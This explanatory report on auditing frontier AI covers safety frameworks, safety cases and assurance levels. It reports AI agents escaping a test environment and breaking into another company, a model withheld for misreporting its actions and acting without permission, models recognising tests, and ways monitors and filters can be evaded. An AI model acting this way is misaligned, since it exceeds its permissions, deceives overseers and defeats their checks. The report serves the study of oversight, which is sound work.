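# Auditing and governance of frontier AI: checking safety claims about misuse, misalignment and institutional disruption

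## Three kinds of risk and the case for outside checks

In frontier AI auditing, outsiders examine the most capable AI systems and the companies that build them to check whether the companies' safety claims are true. Much of the thinking about AI audits borrows from financial auditing, in which auditors read a firm's private books and publish an opinion on its accounts. AI auditing is far younger, and researchers still disagree about how much a favourable opinion from an AI auditor would be worth.

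A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. The term excludes software built for one job, such as a robot taxi's driving system, however good it is. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. Laws often define frontier models by the computing power used to train them instead. The *developer* is the company that trains the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* also counts a company that substantially extends the abilities of an existing frontier model as a developer, but not a bank that builds a customer service on top of a finished one.

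### Misuse, misalignment and institutional disruption

*Misuse* means people deliberately using an AI system to cause harm. For instance, someone with no training in biology might get a model to guide them through making a dangerous pathogen. Developers try to prevent this with *safeguards*, such as training the model to refuse, filtering its answers or monitoring accounts for suspicious requests.

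*Misalignment* means an AI system pursuing aims or taking actions that its developer and users did not intend. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had wanted to measure how well the agents could hack, but had not asked them to attack another company.

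*Institutional disruption* means AI weakening the institutions a society relies on, such as governments, courts, elections, labour markets and the press. Clear cases are harder to point to, because the damage would build up slowly and have many causes. For example, a ministry could hand its analysis to AI systems for years, until nobody on the staff could tell a sound forecast from a bad one, even if each answer it received was harmless.

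A break-in counts as misuse if a criminal orders it from a model, and as misalignment if an agent commits it on its own initiative. The distinction matters to an auditor because the two require different evidence. For misuse, the auditor examines what the model can do and whether the safeguards hold against a determined person. For misalignment, the auditor examines what the model tends to do when no one has told it to do harm, including when no one is watching. Institutional disruption may leave no trace at the developer, and Brundage and colleagues leave such "structural" risks out of their audit design. They concentrate on harms that an auditor can link directly to something a company did or failed to do: misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and certain social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

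### Evaluation, verification and audit

Suppose a developer publishes a claim that its new model, with safeguards on, does not materially help a novice make a biological weapon.

An *evaluation* is any measurement of what a model can do or tends to do. Researchers typically give the system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse the responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). For the claim about novices, an evaluator could ask the model several hundred questions about growing and handling pathogens and count the useful answers. A more expensive evaluation would recruit people without laboratory training, let half of them use the model, and compare how far the two groups get with a harmless stand-in task. Both evaluations produce a number, but to judge the claim, somebody still has to decide how large a difference counts as "materially".

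*Verification* means confirming whether a specific claim is true. The verifier asks what would have to hold for the claim to be right. For the claim about novices, this means asking whether the evaluators tested the same model that customers later received, with the same filters running, whether they tried to get around the safeguards as hard as someone who wants a weapon would, and whom they counted as a novice. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) defines verifiable claims as falsifiable statements whose likelihood of being true can be assessed with evidence and arguments. The claim about novices barely meets this definition, while "We take biological risk seriously" is too vague to meet it.

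An *audit* is a systematic outside examination of a developer's systems and practices, using non-public information, to verify claims and judge them against a standard. Audits always involve verification and may include evaluations, but they are broader than either. An auditor of our claim could read the logs of tests the company left out of its report, ask who approved the release and on what evidence, and check whether some customers receive a version with fewer guardrails. The auditor would then compare the findings with the company's published safety policy or with the law.

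A company can therefore do well in the evaluation and badly in the audit. Its model might refuse every question in the test, yet thieves could easily copy the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) and remove the safeguards. The claim would still be literally true, since it covers only the model "with its safeguards on", but the public would be no safer. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of examining one component and drawing a conclusion about the whole organisation.

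A claim that a model does not give novices real help is also hard to verify, because one novice who gets such help refutes it, but no number of failed attempts quite proves it. If a certain style of request gets past the filters once in a thousand tries, a tester who makes a hundred independent attempts has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure. Much of the argument about AI audits concerns how strongly a failure to find problems supports the claim that there are none.

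### Why the developer's word is not enough

A developer has trained its model and seen it fail in tests, while outsiders have only the product and whatever the company chose to publish. In June 2024 a group of current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind complained of this imbalance in an open letter, which Computer Weekly's *AI firms can't be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* covers. They wrote that the companies held "substantial non-public information" about the limits of their systems and the adequacy of their protective measures, with weak obligations to share some of it with governments and none to share it with civil society. Their complaint carries more weight than an outsider's suspicion because they had seen these companies from the inside.

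The developer also profits from release, so it loses money if it finds its model too dangerous to sell. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early so that a launch can go ahead. This can distort judgement even when everyone is honest, because people in a close team tend to talk each other out of their doubts. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) contrasts this situation with medicine, where drug companies must run clinical trials under a framework that the US Food and Drug Administration sets. The comparison is fair as long as one remembers that drug companies also test their own products, though they are not free to choose the rules.

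AI developers have had much of that freedom. They usually report their tests in a *system card*, a document released with a new model. Brundage and colleagues surveyed practice up to December 2025 and found that system cards often omitted details of method and sometimes did not name the outside evaluators. Readers could rarely tell whether a company had softened or withheld a bad result. "They kind of write their own rules", Brundage said of the companies in an interview for *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026). Laws in California and the European Union have begun to constrain the companies.

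Requiring companies to publish all their evidence could help people misuse the models. For the claim about novices, the best evidence includes the questions that the model answered too well and the tricks that got past its filters, which would serve as instructions if published. Developers already withhold details of how they think someone might use a model to build chemical or biological weapons, and they have a reasonable case for doing so. They also have trade secrets to protect, and the two kinds of secrecy are hard to separate. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, from October 2026, cites a person with knowledge of past dealings who said that what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

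An auditor can get around this by examining the confidential material under agreed protections and publishing a conclusion without the instructions. The public then has to trust the auditor, which is an improvement only if the auditor is competent, sees enough and is independent enough to give an unwelcome answer.

Brundage and colleagues report that government testers in Britain and the United States found safety problems in models before release, and that the developers then fixed those problems. This is good evidence that outside testers find faults, but it is much less useful for deciding what to conclude when they find none.

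Insurers, business customers and developers, as well as the public, have reasons to want safety claims checked. An insurer cannot sensibly price a risk that it cannot see, and a business customer may want more than the seller's assurance before it relies on a model. Brundage and colleagues argued in 2020 that a developer that would like to be careful may hesitate if it cannot check whether its competitors are cutting corners.

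### From a proposal in 2020 to AVERI

That 2020 report, which Miles Brundage led while he worked at OpenAI, is a convenient starting point for the modern proposal. By then more than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles, but outsiders had no good way to tell whether anyone followed them. Brundage and his co-authors pointed out that airline passengers rely on the technologies, laws and institutions around a manufacturer, not on its publicity about safety. The first of the report's ten recommendations was that a coalition of interested parties create a task force on how to conduct and fund third-party audits.

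This was a modest request. The paper acknowledged that there were no established techniques for auditing AI systems, and it left open who should do the work. The options ranged from an independent body with government-backed power to impose sanctions to a company auditing itself and publishing some of the results. The paper also covered AI in general, including privacy and fairness, rather than focusing on the few most capable models.

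In March 2024 the AI developer Anthropic argued in *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* that its own safety policy, and similar policies elsewhere, were insufficient because each depended on the decisions of a single private firm. The company expected that the law would eventually require some form of third-party testing for widely deployed models. It proposed a quick, broad automated stage that would err on the side of raising alarms, followed by a more thorough examination, probably with human experts, wherever the first stage found a possible problem. It suggested starting with tests of whether models could help with biological weapons and complex cyberattacks.

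Anthropic had mixed interests, as any developer would. It wanted a small, carefully limited set of mandatory tests and warned that burdensome tests would favour companies with greater resources. Its proposal centred on testing models. Anthropic mentioned auditing companies' testing procedures but did not ask for outsiders to examine the whole company.

Brundage and his new co-authors asked for exactly that in January 2026. He had left OpenAI in October 2024 and co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit think tank that works on standards and pilot projects for audits and does not aim to become a large auditing firm. Kahn reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million by its launch. Its funders include a specialist AI insurer, which has a use for audits, and several employees and alumni of frontier AI companies. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI*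 that no donor provides a majority of the money.

*Frontier AI Auditing* was published at the launch with 48 authors, not all of whom endorse every claim in it. It proposes that audits cover the company as well as its models, including how the company makes safety decisions, protects its models from theft and uses models it has not released. It also proposes four assurance levels, so that readers can tell how thorough an audit was. The paper acknowledges that auditing in this sense did not yet exist, and that most outside evaluators had no more access to a model than an ordinary customer.

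Demand for outside evaluation then grew faster than planned. After the summer's incidents, the heads of leading AI companies committed to it, and in November OpenAI named four assessors. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises the terms of the arrangement for leaving the company too much control.

### Two answers

Can an audit verify a safety claim, then, or can it only report that the auditors found no fault?

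Brundage and colleagues argue that audits can give people "justified confidence", though not certainty, even if they distrust the companies. How much confidence an audit justifies depends on what the auditors saw for themselves and what they had to accept on the company's word. As support, they cite accountants and security testers in other industries, who routinely handle sensitive information and reach conclusions that others use. They also discuss failures, including Enron and Wirecard, and the "expectations gap", which is the accounting term for the difference between the public's belief that a clean audit rules out fraud and the more limited assurance that auditors promise. The strongest levels of assurance they describe, including the top level, at which an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, are not yet feasible, so that part of their case is a forecast.

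Others think that present methods cannot support the confidence that audits would lend. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, focus on tests that observe only a model's outputs. A model that conceals a dangerous property during such a test leaves the same record as a model that never had it. This is a worse problem than the filter that fails once in a thousand tries, because more testing would help with the filter but would only produce more of the same record here. A safety claim may be true and still be what Seth and Sankarapu call *fragile*, which means that either an independent party cannot reproducibly check it under comparable conditions or the structure of the evidence does not support the step from evidence to claim.

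Seth and Sankarapu apply this argument only to the most serious claims, such as the absence of hidden aims or a firm limit on catastrophic capability. They accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for measuring bias or for showing that a model has some ability. They do not think researchers can yet close the gap by studying a model's internal computations. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, raised a related doubt, telling NPR that it is very hard to ensure that test results are informative outside the specific settings of the test.

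Even if the tests were perfect, auditors could have a financial reason to be lenient with the companies that hire them. Scholl raises this objection in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* (July 2026), which argues against proposals for a market of government-licensed private auditors. Scholl draws a comparison with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and an agency that withheld the top rating could lose the business to a more compliant rival. Brundage and colleagues also see this danger, and call for disclosure of financial ties and for standard terms that would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor.

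Both sides want auditors to see more than a model's answers, so they are closer than their conclusions suggest. They differ over how much people should rely on audits until auditors have that access. An auditor with weak tests can still write an honest report if it states what the tests could not have detected. But customers, insurers and governments may not read that part. Accounting has long had an "expectations gap", in which people think an audit assures them of more than it does.

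## Company safety frameworks and safety cases

Auditors of frontier AI developers mostly check them against rules the developers wrote themselves, whereas financial auditors use accounting rules that the audited firm did not write. A developer sets out these rules in its *safety framework*, a published policy that ties levels of dangerous capability to the safeguards the company must have in place. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first such policy that September. METR later counted twelve such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Some laws now require developers to publish a framework but leave much of its content up to the company.

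### From risk area to decision

Companies begin a safety framework by choosing which risk areas to cover. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks three: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It prioritizes risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Slow institutional damage, such as a ministry's loss of expertise, would have trouble meeting these criteria because it is hard to measure and happens gradually. OpenAI handles persuasion outside the framework, partly by restricting the use of its tools for political campaigns. Google DeepMind included harmful manipulation in the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. An auditor who held each company to its own framework would therefore check for manipulation at Google DeepMind but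 could overlook it at OpenAI.

For each area, the company then sets a *capability threshold*, a description of what a model must be able to do before stricter rules apply. OpenAI has two thresholds. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a model with Critical capability could open new ones. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's Responsible Scaling Policy has thresholds for models that could automate AI research and for models that could help develop novel biological or chemical weapons.

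The company tests its models against the thresholds, typically during training, before deployment and afterwards. The results are often unclear, and a careful company treats a model as having crossed a threshold unless it can show otherwise. OpenAI began planning as though each new model could reach its High threshold in cybersecurity before it had treated any model as High in that area.

A model that crosses a threshold must have the safeguards required at that level. Under OpenAI's framework, a High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before deployment, and a Critical model also needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review OpenAI's decision on whether the safeguards are good enough, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees that decision, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). At Anthropic,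 senior executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body that appoints some of the directors) can veto major advances in capability.

An auditor can check much of this from records, including whether the company ran the tests it promised on the model it released, and whether the right people saw the results before the launch. It is much harder to check whether the safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk, because the term has no numerical threshold. An auditor who disagreed with OpenAI on that point could offer a second opinion but could not easily call the decision a breach.

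### GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at Critical. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that level, and by 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which is enough for a model to reach Critical. The first is that the model can, without human help, find unknown security flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them. The second is that it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

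In OpenAI's tests, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better on this test than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. With experts directing the assessment, Astra broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the underlying computer, and combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to get from ordinary user rights to full control.

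One browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems, so OpenAI seems to have chosen the more cautious interpretation. The finding is more believable because it lost the company time and sales, though a reputation for unmatched power also has some commercial value.

OpenAI went ahead with Astra's release after the model reached Critical, but changed the terms. It delayed parts of Astra's development and release. From 7 August it required monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools, as OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes. It reserved the most advanced cyber abilities for a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow. Everyone else would get a model with stricter safeguards, which OpenAI warned might interrupt legitimate work, even work unrelated to security, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit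 access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports. For developers who use the model through OpenAI's API, a task stops if the misalignment monitor flags it.

OpenAI then judged that these safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. In its own tests, which used *jailbreaks* (prompts designed to get around a model's training), Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but about one request in twelve still got past the model's refusals, leaving the filters and monitoring to deal with it. It is hard to judge whether 91.5% is enough, because the published definition of Critical contains no figure to compare it with and OpenAI chose the requests.

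### What a safety case adds

A developer that wants to justify deploying a system needs an argument that connects its test results to that decision. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers in safety-critical industries have long used them. The developer states a top claim, breaks it into sub-claims that would together make it true, and attaches evidence to each. A critic can then point to the exact step that fails, which is difficult with a system card that lists many test results and ends with a favourable judgement.

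Safety cases for AI rest on three main kinds of argument. The simplest is that the model lacks the ability to cause the harm. If this is true, it hardly matters who uses the model or what the model is inclined to do. But the argument can fail with the next model, and it has already failed for Astra in the case of cyberattacks.

A developer can instead argue that safeguards prevent a capable model from doing harm. Safeguards against misuse are mostly refusals, filters and monitoring, while for misalignment the developer relies on isolated computing environments and on monitors that can halt the model. Evidence that these safeguards work has to come from people or systems that try hard to defeat them.

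The remaining argument is that the model can be trusted not to do the harm, even though it has the ability and the opportunity. In sketches of possible safety cases from 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that it was not yet obvious how to rule out certain threats once models had sophisticated strategic abilities. Evidence that a model can't be trusted is easier to find. In September 2026, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without permission, according to a *Wall Street Journal* interview that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

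Anthropic's August 2026 report shows how a developer combines these arguments. Its case about misalignment has eight main claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that its safeguards would probably limit the damage from several kinds of misalignment. Another is that severe, unnoticed misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Four sub-claims support this, about experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training these models received, and the company's tests of their behaviour. Anthropic states each sub-claim more weakly, using "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

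Several weak pieces of evidence can add up to strong evidence, but only if they do not share a weakness. Suppose three checks would each miss a badly misaligned model half the time. If they fail independently, all three miss it one time in eight, but if they all fail for the same reason, such as the model recognising that it is being tested, they still miss it half the time. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its case that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. An outside reviewer would do well to start with this limitation, because it could weaken several sub-claims at once.

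### The biological-weapon claim as a safety case

The earlier claim about novices and biological weapons covered only a model with its safeguards on. A safety case also has to cover what happens if the safeguards are removed, so its top claim should be the broader one that releasing the model will not materially help a novice make such a weapon. The developer could support this claim with four sub-claims.

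1. Capability: even without safeguards, the model would give a novice little real help.
2. Refusals and filters: the released model withholds whatever dangerous help it could give.
3. Monitoring: the developer notices people who keep trying and cuts them off before they succeed.
4. Security: nobody can steal the weights and run the model without these protections.

If the capability sub-claim is true, the developer barely needs the others. If it is false, the developer needs all three of the others.

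The evidence on capability comes from the question sets and novice trials described earlier, and it is often inconclusive. TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the available biology tests could neither rule out a high risk nor prove one. When the capability sub-claim is undecided, a cautious developer has to assume it is false. An outsider could repeat the question sets fairly cheaply if the developer supplied a version of the model without refusals, but few outsiders could afford to run their own novice trial.

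According to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6 gets better at cybersecurity* (2026), OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to refuse forbidden biological requests even when users disguised them. OpenAI also screened answers as the model wrote them and sometimes held back a risky answer until a more capable model had reviewed it. The company had automated systems and outside experts attack these defences.

Anthropic pays members of the public who find ways around its filters. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal of building an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of participants in these schemes combined. The company compared an automated system with the schemes that tested its biological-weapon filters between April and September 2026, and declared the goal complete in October. This is encouraging, because a developer with such a system can test every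 change to its filters without waiting for outside participants. But Anthropic built the system, ran the comparison and judged the result.

Outsiders can test this sub-claim better than the other three because anyone with an ordinary account can try to get a forbidden answer. Getting one reveals a real fault, though failing to get one proves much less.

The monitoring sub-claim matters because an imperfect filter can still give fairly good protection if the developer stops people early. Suppose again that one dangerous request in a thousand gets through, and that the developer closes an account after 50 suspicious requests. Someone with a single account then has about a 5% chance of success. Someone who opens 20 accounts can make a thousand attempts, and has a 63% chance unless the developer realises that the accounts belong to the same person.

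OpenAI looks for patterns of misuse across accounts. To show that such monitoring works, a developer could report how many planted test accounts its staff caught, and how quickly. Outsiders cannot check these figures from public information, but with the company's consent, an auditor could open disguised accounts, behave suspiciously and see how the company responded. A statement that the company knows of no serious misuse would be weak evidence, because a company with poor monitoring would say the same.

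Evidence that the weights are secure would include attempted break-ins by hired specialists, records of who has copied the files, and a count of the employees who could copy them alone. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's current policy recommends that the industry guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive, and refers to the fourth level of a security scale from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Security firms do comparable work for banks, so an auditor could use existing methods but would need access to the company. Even a good inspection today could not prove that nobody copied the weights last year, and the developer cannot undo a theft the way it can repair a failed filter.

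An outsider with no special access can therefore directly examine only part of one of the four sub-claims. Unless the developer grants more access, the public has to trust what it says about the rest.

### Safety cases before training runs

Safety frameworks developed mainly around decisions to release models. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were still being tested, before any release. On 29 September OpenAI published guidelines that apply safety cases to an earlier stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three parts: alignment training, containment and monitoring. A developer can make little use of the inability argument at this stage, because it does not yet know what the training run will produce.

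Some of the proposals would help an auditor directly. OpenAI recommends recording what agents do in storage that nobody can alter, so that investigators can rely on the records. It also recommends tracking how often models recognise that they are being tested, and setting levels at which this would block further progress. Another proposal is that developers hide a model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders that assign rewards. If the reasoning affected the reward, the model could learn to write innocent-looking reasoning while still cheating, which would make monitors that read the reasoning much less useful.

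OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged how hard it would be to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not use of the finished model inside or outside the company. Mowshowitz doubted the guidelines would be enough, but thought that fully implementing them would put OpenAI far ahead of present practice. By 18 November, the company reported that it had introduced safety cases and that a model had to pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use and from there to customers.

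Flaws found at OpenAI are already a reason to want outsiders to read these cases. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems that they had found during a pilot review, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. A safety case that relied on complete monitoring would have contained a false sub-claim, and outside readers could not have known. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had since fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

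### When the company rewrites the standard

The main objection to auditing a company against its own framework is that the company can change the framework when it becomes inconvenient. For example, Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind, but version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped that pledge. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not stop developing a model it classed as dangerous if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*.

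Anthropic gave several reasons. The thresholds were ambiguous, and when models came close to them, the company could not tell whether they had crossed them. It had hoped that governments would turn policies like its own into law, but the United States had moved towards prioritising competitiveness and growth, and a strict federal law looked unlikely. Anthropic also argued in the policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, that if careful developers paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

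The biology tests show that it can be unclear whether a model is dangerous, but that uncertainty is at least as good a reason for caution as for dropping the pledge. The argument from competition is coherent, since a company that stops while its rivals carry on may well achieve little. But every developer can make this argument at almost any time, so it would excuse abandoning nearly any burdensome safety rule. Later events also weaken it somewhat. In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and in September it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, with strong competitors still at work. The pause was short, but a company can evidently accept some delay while competing.

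In exchange, Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of planned safety measures and, every three to six months, a risk report, with provision for outside review. It also separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change at Anthropic, thinks that specific commitments were a mistake and that aspirational goals work better. Mowshowitz credits the company with announcing the change in advance, but argues that it broke promises people had relied on. He sees the new policy as a plan that Anthropic can change whenever it likes.

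Suppose Anthropic trains a model past a dangerous threshold without adequate safeguards, after a rival has released something similar. An auditor could have reported a broken commitment under the old policy but may have nothing to report under the new one, even though the model is just as dangerous. A favourable audit against a company's own framework therefore shows that the company followed its current commitments, but it supports a claim about safety only if the framework itself is good enough.

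The old pledge was also less useful to an auditor than it looked, because if Anthropic could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, an auditor would have struggled to prove a breach. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, had already criticised such policies for giving weak justification for their numbers and for having no way to hold a company accountable if it placed a model in too low a category. A risk report full of specific statements may give auditors more to check than a pledge that depends on an unclear threshold.

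Not every revision weakens the rules. OpenAI tightened its monitoring in August and announced that it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023, as its models reached the framework's thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Forbidding changes would preserve bad thresholds along with good ones. But companies tend to revise their rules just when those rules start to matter, and readers of an audit need to know about the revisions. Anthropic's August report lists changes to its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, six months after the larger revision. An auditor could judge each model against the version in force when its training began, and report separately on any later changes.

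An external standard would be a more thorough remedy. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. That could make it harder for one company to relax the rules alone, though the companies under audit would still help write them.

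## How deep an audit goes: access and assurance levels

Auditors can judge a company only on the evidence they have seen, however good the standard is. Suppose two auditors apply the same safety framework to the same developer, and both report no breach. One spent three weeks sending questions to a model, and the other spent two years reading logs, interviewing staff and examining the weights. Anyone who relies on the result needs to know which kind of audit it was. Brundage and colleagues propose four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs) to give them this information.

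Auditors in other industries distinguish "limited" from "reasonable" assurance. The top AAL is based partly on arms control, where each side must assume that the other may cheat. The level describes the audit, not the company, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are very poor.

### The four levels

The table gives the main features of each level as Brundage and colleagues described them in January 2026. API access means sending prompts to a model over a network and receiving its answers.

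| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Access | API access to several versions of one system, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of logs; safety cases; records of decisions and computing use; staff interviews | White-box access to all models; training data; authority to examine any system or decision | As AAL-3, plus tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections of buildings |
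| Methods | The auditor's own tests for dangerous capabilities; limited attacks on safeguards; interviews with key staff | Repeating some of the company's tests; extensive attacks; checking whether the model underperforms on purpose | Automated monitoring; study of model internals; review of major decisions as they happen | Several separately chosen teams; hardware checks; attacks on the verification tools themselves |
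| Example conclusion | Three weeks of API tests produced no evidence of reliable help with novel cyberattacks | The auditor reproduced the company's capability tests, and the company followed its release procedure | The auditor sees all major training runs, and no hidden run exceeds the agreed size | The company kept to agreed limits on dangerous fine-tuning, even allowing for attempts to cheat |
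| Can detect | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in policy; basic failures of safeguards | Negligence; cherry-picked results; departures from policy in the areas examined | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs |
| Cannot detect | Abilities that only skilled testers can bring out; undisclosed systems; any intentional concealment | Faults outside the sample; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring tools | Evasion techniques unknown to the designers; unknown flaws in trusted cryptography |
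| Estimated cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Forecast readiness | Already feasible | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027 | Possibly late 2027 |

The costs are loose estimates, and the dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 assumed that significant investment would begin soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. A company might count as leading if, within the past year, it produced a system less than three months behind the best. AAL-1 is a modest minimum, since some other industries would not call such a brief engagement an audit.

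The rows on what each level can detect are based on judgement rather than measured rates of missed faults. As one measure, the paper suggests checking whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. This would expose careless auditors, but not a weakness they all share.

### Honest mistakes and deception

The most important boundary on the scale is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. Up to AAL-2, auditors look for error and negligence but assume that the company is not trying to deceive them. From AAL-3 up, they also try to detect deception.

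In an AAL-1 audit of the earlier claim about novices and biological weapons, the company might give the auditor a version of the model without refusals and state that it is otherwise the one customers will get. The auditor would test it for a few weeks and largely take that statement on trust. If an engineer supplied an older, weaker version by mistake, the auditor could easily accept the claim after testing the wrong model.

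At AAL-2, the auditor would compare statistical signatures of the two models' outputs, which should catch this mistake. The auditor would also repeat some of the company's biology tests and read the records of the release decision. If the company had run a test ten times and published only the most reassuring result, the auditor could find the other nine in the logs. But the company supplies the logs, and an auditor at this level would probably not notice if someone had deleted those nine runs before handing them over.

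An AAL-3 auditor can choose what to examine and has records of how the company used its chips. If those records show ten test runs but the logs show only one, the company has to explain the other nine. To hide them, it would have to falsify several kinds of record consistently. Even so, Brundage and colleagues think that someone who expects the company to exploit every opportunity to cheat would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high. AAL-4 is meant for such sceptics, for instance a government that wants to verify an AI agreement with a rival country, but it depends on hardware and cryptographic checks that are not yet ready.

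Auditors can reasonably assume that a company is acting in good faith when they look for many kinds of faults. METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring that looked like engineering oversights, which a company has good reason to help outsiders find. The assumption is least safe when an honest answer would delay a valuable product, which is also when the public most needs the audit.

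Deception is also hard to rule out because a small act can have large consequences. An employee can switch off a safety feature in a moment, or carry the weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. The auditor therefore needs evidence that the records are complete as well as accurate, and completeness is much harder to establish.

### Four abstraction errors

Brundage and colleagues describe four ways an auditor can make an abstraction error, which means judging a whole company by one part of it.

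*Portfolio blindness* means examining the most visible or best-behaved system and treating it as typical of the company's systems. For example, a company's public chatbot might refuse every question about pathogens, while a version for a pharmaceutical customer answers them and the company's own researchers use a stronger model with no filters. A favourable report on the chatbot would be accurate, but it would not cover the riskier systems.

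*Configuration drift* occurs when the weights stay the same but the software around them changes. Suppose an auditor tests a model in March, when it has no internet access. In April the company connects it to a search engine and relaxes a filter. The audit report still names the right model, but the system it describes is no longer in use.

A system can also be unsafe when each of its parts is safe. A model may refuse to plan an attack but answer twenty innocent-looking questions in separate chats, and the user can then combine the answers into a plan. Conversely, strong controls can keep a model with worrying tendencies fairly safe. An auditor who tested only the model would therefore underestimate the risk in the first case and overestimate it in the second.

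The remaining error is a *boundary mismatch* in security. A company might check its customers' identities, limit their requests and watch for abuse, yet let hundreds of employees copy the model's weights. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier AI companies have already had research-related intellectual property stolen.

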